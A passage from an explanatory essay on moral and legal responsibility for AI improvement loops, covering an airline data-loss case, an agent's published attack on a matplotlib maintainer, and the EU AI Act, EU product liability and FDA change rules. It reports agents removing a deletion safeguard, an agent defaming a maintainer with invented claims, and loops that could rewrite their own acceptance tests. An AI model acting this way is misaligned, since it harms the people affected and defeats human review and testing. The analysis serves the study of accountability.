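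*Tracking* requires the system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The airline's loop fails the tracking condition. The airline had a good reason for the confirmation, to protect passengers who share a name, but nothing in the loop represented that reason, so the loop responded only to the wish for fewer calls. A test with two passengers called Anna Berg would have made it respond to both reasons.

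The tracing condition fails less obviously. It requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for it. The engineer accepted responsibility for the release but did not understand the change. The loop's designer understood that agents could remove safeguards but assumed that the engineer would answer for each release.

The tracking condition does not settle whose reasons count if the airline cares more about speed and its passengers care more about their data. A company can reduce the tracing condition to paperwork by putting somebody's name on a form, which creates another crumple zone. Both conditions are more useful for designing a loop than for assigning blame afterwards.

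### Who owes what for the lost data

The table assigns each kind of responsibility to four parties, on the assumption that the loop's designer is an airline employee and that an outside company developed the model. These assignments are moral judgements, independent of liability law.

| | Model developer | Loop designer | Approver | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Remote: supplied the model | Let agents remove safeguards without a special test | Released the change | Ran the loop on real data with one backup |
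| Duty | Test the model and disclose known faults | Protect steps that prevent permanent damage | Check what the role allowed time to check | Provide backups, time and a person in charge |
| Explanation | How the model tends to handle such requests | Why the loop could make this change | What the summary contained and why it seemed enough | A full account to the passengers |
| Blame | None on these facts | Considerable | Little | Considerable |
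| Compensation | None on these facts | None personally | None personally | All of it, to the passengers |

The designer deserves more blame than the approver because the designer decided what the loop could change and what the approver would see. The airline should pay because it gained from the faster merging and can spread the cost, whereas the passengers had no say. Some philosophers doubt that a company can deserve blame apart from the people in it. If they are right, the blame belongs to the managers who chose to keep a single backup.

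Small changes to the facts would alter the table. If the summary had read "removes the confirmation before deletion", the approver would deserve much more blame and the designer somewhat less. If the developer had known that its model's summaries often leave out removed safeguards and had kept quiet, the developer would share both the blame and the cost. If an outside supplier had designed the loop with a mandatory review for deletions and the airline had switched off the review, most of the designer's blame would move to the airline.

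The two agents are not in the table, although they were causes. Either could provide useful evidence by describing what it did, but the airline would still owe the passengers an explanation. *Tragic Choices* reports that Tigard is open to attributing some kinds of responsibility to machines, and that the philosopher Christian List compares some AI systems to group agents such as companies. Holding an AI responsible would do little for the passengers unless it had its own money or someone else would pay on its behalf.

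### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In an essay, Radoff imagines an agent that uses a public software library, finds a problem and submits a fix on its own. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. According to Willison (2026), the change might have made the library slightly faster, and it responded to a request the project had labelled as suitable for beginners.

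Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the agent's request. For any new code, the project requires a person who understands the change. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched him and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologised and kept submitting changes to other projects.

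The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Its anonymous operator (here a person, not an operator agent) came forward in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh reprints in a later post, the operator describes giving the agent very little guidance and usually replying "you respond, dont ask me" when it mentioned a comment on its work. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

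OpenClaw keeps an agent's character in a text file called SOUL.md, which is part of the harness. The version the operator shared included an instruction not to "stand down" if the agent was right, and ended with a sentence that described the file as "yours to evolve". The agent therefore seems to have had permission to rewrite its own character. The operator may be the only source for that last sentence, because the copy the agent published lacks the last several lines. But OpenClaw's default file also includes an instruction for agents to edit it, so the claim is plausible.

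It is not known whether the agent used this permission. The operator could not tell when the line about not standing down was added to the file. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human wrote them, while others read like a model's writing.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent attacked him without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person pretended to be an agent. The timing supports the first explanation, since the code change, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity. The operator's anonymity and the lack of logs beyond the agent's activity on GitHub count against it. All three figures are estimates by the target of the attack alone.

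A human deserves blame under each explanation, though for different things. If the operator wrote the combative lines, the fault was a careless set-up. If the agent wrote them, the fault was letting an agent control its own character and publish, with nobody checking either. If the operator directed or wrote the attack, the attack was deliberate. Who wrote the file therefore affects how much blame the operator deserves, but not whether a person is responsible. Ignorance cannot excuse what followed either, because after hearing about the criticism, the operator told the agent only to "act more professional" and kept it running for six days after the attack.

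OpenClaw's developers and the model companies had smaller parts. The developers chose to invite agents by default to edit their own character, and should at least consider whether that is wise for agents that can publish. The model companies had less opportunity to notice anything, because the operator switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

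Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had no way to find the person responsible. He wrote at the time that whoever deploys such an agent is responsible in theory, but that in practice nobody can find out whose computer it runs on. A rule that every agent must have an identifiable owner would help with this problem, but the philosophical arguments about control do not. The operator eventually gave an explanation but remains anonymous, which protects them from any demand for compensation. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub to keep its account as a public record of what it had done.

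## What the law says about software that changes after release

Safety law usually requires a product to be assessed before it is sold. This works for a kettle, which doesn't change after sale. Software in an improvement loop may be a very different program a year later, so someone has to decide whether the original assessment still covers it and who must pay if it causes harm. A company may legally owe compensation even if it isn't morally to blame.

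Most of the loops described so far fall outside the strictest rules. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. A program for editing websites, for example, does not become high-risk just because agents rewrite it every day.

A medical product is a better test case. Suppose a company sells a ward monitor, an AI program that reads hospital patients' heart rate, breathing and blood pressure and alerts a nurse when a patient is getting worse. An operator agent runs the monitor and reports faults, such as needless alarms. A code agent fixes the faults, and every version that passes the acceptance gate goes to the hospitals.

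### When a changed AI system counts as a new one

Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

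Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. Under Article 43, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if only its current user will keep using it. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes the modified system as a new AI system.

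Whether a change is substantial does not depend on its size or on who wrote it. A one-line patch that silences an alarm may be substantial, while a complete rewrite that leaves the monitor's behaviour and risks unchanged may not be.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, discusses some borderline cases. In one, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then adds attendance records and video analysis and uses it to judge existing staff for promotion. This is probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the term applies if the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings, which changes no code but may change who gets interviews.

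CERRE suggests that the Commission's guidelines, which were still unfinished in June 2026, list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks. Its proposed list includes retraining the model, adding tools, revising system prompts, and changing agent scaffolding or human oversight. That covers most of a harness, so a loop that rewrites only its own instructions could still trigger a new assessment. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from rules that make updates easy, were among the companies that gave CERRE support or input for this series, though CERRE says its research is independent.

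### Changes determined in advance

The Act has two exceptions for planned changes. Under its definition of a substantial modification, a change foreseen in the initial assessment is not substantial. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Annex IV, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in part, requires a detailed description of such changes and of the technical means that keep the system compliant.

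A code agent's patches may or may not count as learning. Recital 128 describes a learning system as one that automatically adapts how it carries out its functions. Adjusting an alarm threshold fits that description better than writing a new feature does. The question may not matter, because the first exception applies whether or not the system learns.

A provider's advance description of changes probably has to be more specific than "any change that passes our tests". That wording is hardly detailed, and if it were enough, nothing the improvement loop did could ever count as a substantial modification. CERRE also reads the rules as keeping changes within the limits of the original risk assessment. A provider can choose how much that assessment covers. A broad one takes more work before release but saves reassessments later.

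### Human oversight and feedback loops

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to build a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and remain aware of automation bias. The overseers must also be able to disregard the system's output and stop it. In a hospital, for example, a nurse should be able to recognise a doubtful alert and overrule it.

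These duties concern the system in use. Article 14 does not require anyone to read a code change before release, so a nurse could attend to every alert even if no human had ever read the code that produced it. The closest duty is in Article 17, which requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications but does not require a human to review each one. A provider could probably rely on automated checks to approve many changes if it could show that the system still complied.

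The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is also weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a warning in the monitor's manual will do little to help a nurse who has too many patients to check each alert.

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closer to addressing the improvement loop. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

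The ward monitor could easily have this problem. When a correct alert leads a nurse to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. A code agent working from such records may make the monitor less sensitive because its alerts were useful. To prevent this, the maker would have to include the treatment in the records and test new versions on cases where doctors had judged whether the alert was right.

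The Act also requires providers to collect experience from a system's use and look for anything that needs correction. An operator agent's fault reports could help providers meet this duty, so the law allows the first half of an improvement loop, in which the agent finds faults by using the software.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under Article 25, another organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it in a way that leaves it high-risk, or changes the purpose of an AI system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

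The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

An AI agent cannot be a provider, because the definition covers only people, companies, public authorities and other bodies. If a hospital uses its own code agent on the ward monitor and the agent makes a substantial modification, the hospital becomes the provider. If the maker's improvement loop makes the modification, the maker remains the provider. The Act does not make clear who the provider is when the maker sells the monitor with a code agent inside and the hospital lets that agent act on complaints from its own wards.

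### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14, 15, 17 and 25, to these dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring.
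- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The first group would otherwise have had to comply from 2 August 2026. The amendments did not change the definition of substantial modification or the rule on reassessment. They specified the original provider's duty to help a new provider and added fines for failing to do so. They also allow the Commission to relax some requirements for products already covered by safety laws that give equal protection, which could affect the ward monitor.

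A high-risk system already on the market when the Act's requirements take effect for its type is exempt until its design changes significantly. The maker can sell more copies of the same model without losing the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. According to the 2024 text of the Act published by the Council of the European Union, a significant change means essentially the same as a substantial modification.

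A ward monitor released in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years if nobody changed it much, but one that repairs itself might lose the exemption within weeks of August 2028. This gives companies a reason to avoid changing old systems, even to fix some faults. The incentive is weaker for medical devices because they have to meet other safety laws the whole time.

### Liability for a defective update

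Reassessment concerns whether a company may sell or use a system. If the monitor misses a dying patient, liability law determines who must compensate the family. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless.

The directive treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. People, but not companies, can claim compensation under it for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data that they did not use professionally. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it disputed whether software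 was a product.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. This defence would be very useful to the maker of a self-repairing monitor, whose worst faults may appear years later. However, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, the defence fails if the defect came from an update, a missing update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Control includes changes by others that the manufacturer authorised. A maker that builds an improvement loop and sends out its patches would therefore find it hard to argue that the patches were outside its control.

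Under the directive, a court judging whether a product was defective also considers the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after release. The directive's introduction adds that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Radoff's remark that no individual agent was designed to make the improvement would therefore be a poor defence.

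Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. The modifier can avoid liability for defects in parts the modification did not affect. According to DataGuidance, the directive treats a product substantially modified through an update or continuous learning as newly placed on the market. A monitor first sold in 2025 would probably come under the new directive after such a change in 2027.

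A manufacturer can still defend itself, for example by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Showing that its own tests missed the fault is not enough. An injured person must prove the defect and that it caused the harm, though courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume some of these facts when the technology makes proof too difficult. A complete record of versions, tests and patches would help both sides.

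The two EU laws therefore treat planned changes differently. A provider that describes a change in advance may avoid a new assessment under the AI Act, but it is still liable if the change makes the product defective.

### Change control plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed method for approving changes in advance. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

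The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it first finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the planned changes and states how the device's performance or behaviour will differ. It also says whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will reach every device or only some.
2. **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer explains what data it will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and how the update will reach users. It fixes the acceptance criteria beforehand.
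3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers their combined effect and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

A plan for the ward monitor might allow the alarm threshold to change within a stated range. Each new version would have to catch at least 92% of the deteriorating patients in a protected set of records, with no more than a stated number of false alarms. If a version failed, the manufacturer would keep the old one and record the failure.

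The guidance recommends that the plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, all within the device's intended use. A change outside the plan is subject to the ordinary rules, which generally require a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission.

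This arrangement closely resembles an improvement loop with a narrow editable scope and an acceptance gate. The main difference is that an outside authority, the FDA, approves the scope and the gate before the loop starts. The FDA does not then read every patch.

### One self-repairing monitor under three sets of rules

The table shows how the rules apply to five changes the loop might make to the ward monitor. It assumes that the maker runs the loop, that the high-risk requirements already apply, and that the EU assessment and the FDA plan both cover a range of alarm thresholds.

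| Change | EU AI Act | EU product liability | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops a crash when a sensor comes loose | Probably not substantial | Maker liable if the repair is defective | Usually no new submission if it only restores the authorised design |
| Moves the alarm threshold within the range | Not substantial | Maker liable if the new threshold makes the monitor defective | Allowed after the planned tests |
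| Uses nurses' notes as a new input | Probably substantial | Maker liable, probably for a new product | Probably a new submission |
| Recommends drug doses | Substantial, because the purpose is new | Maker liable for a new product | New submission |
| Rewrites its own acceptance tests | Outside the planned changes, and substantial if it affects compliance | Maker liable for any resulting defect | New submission for the changed plan |

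The first two changes fit all three systems well, and many useful repairs are probably of this kind. The last one adds a legal reason to prevent the loop from modifying the evaluator, because the FDA authorised the tests as part of the plan.

### Where an open-ended loop does not fit

Both the AI Act's exception and the FDA's plans depend on describing changes in advance. The agents in *Hyperagents* invented a memory file and a score tracker that no manufacturer could have listed in a plan. A manufacturer could have listed only the permitted files and the tests, which give little indication of what the new software will do.

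Small changes can also add up. Suppose a badly written plan lets the share of deteriorating patients that the monitor catches fall by up to 0.5 percentage points with each update, in exchange for fewer false alarms. After ten updates, the share could fall from 92% to 87%, so the monitor would miss 50 more of every 1,000 such patients, even though every update obeyed the plan. A plan should therefore compare each version with the one the authority assessed. US law has a similar rule for manufacturers that use an existing device as the standard for a new one. They must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, not with one changed under a plan.

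Some risks arise from the way products interact. CERRE imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and the third uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first vendor improves its system's accuracy for elderly patients in a planned update. The risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward alarm may work less well even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, and it is unclear which vendor should have noticed the problem. The hospital can see all four systems but may lack the technical information to test them together.

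Changes of purpose raise a similar problem. Article 25 works when a company decides to use an ordinary AI system for hiring, but an office assistant that can plan and use tools might start ranking job applicants as a step in a larger task, without anyone choosing that use. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to such cases. The amended Act mentions agentic AI in a list of codes for the bodies that assess products, but this does not determine who becomes the provider.

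Someone must also decide whether each change stays within the plan, even if the loop produces 50 patches a week. A code agent that makes this decision is judging its own work. A manufacturer could have a separate program block any patch that changes files or settings outside a permitted list, and send the blocked patches to a person. This would make the loop less open-ended, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for a device that warns nurses about dying patients.

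Product liability is best suited to an open-ended improvement loop, because a court can examine the harmful version afterwards without needing a list of expected changes. But compensation comes only after the injury, and liability deters a company only if the company expects victims to discover what happened.

### Bills before the US Congress

The FDA's plans cover medical devices, and the United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, the most capable models. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

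The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, covers unplanned behaviour most fully. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a code agent disabled the ward monitor's alarm without being asked to, an injured patient might have a claim against the company that developed the agent's model. Under the EU directive, the claim would fall first on the maker of the monitor, though the manufacturer of a defective component can also be liable. The scope of the American rule would depend on its final wording, including what counts as unintended when a customer has told an agent that it may change anything.

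The same draft would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Such limits, like Amodei's proposed waiting period, address loops that help build new models, but they would hardly affect a loop that repairs hospital software. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This resembles the FDA's first approval of a device, but it would not by itself control how customers' agents later rewrite the harness around the model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to satisfy several sets of rules about the same change.
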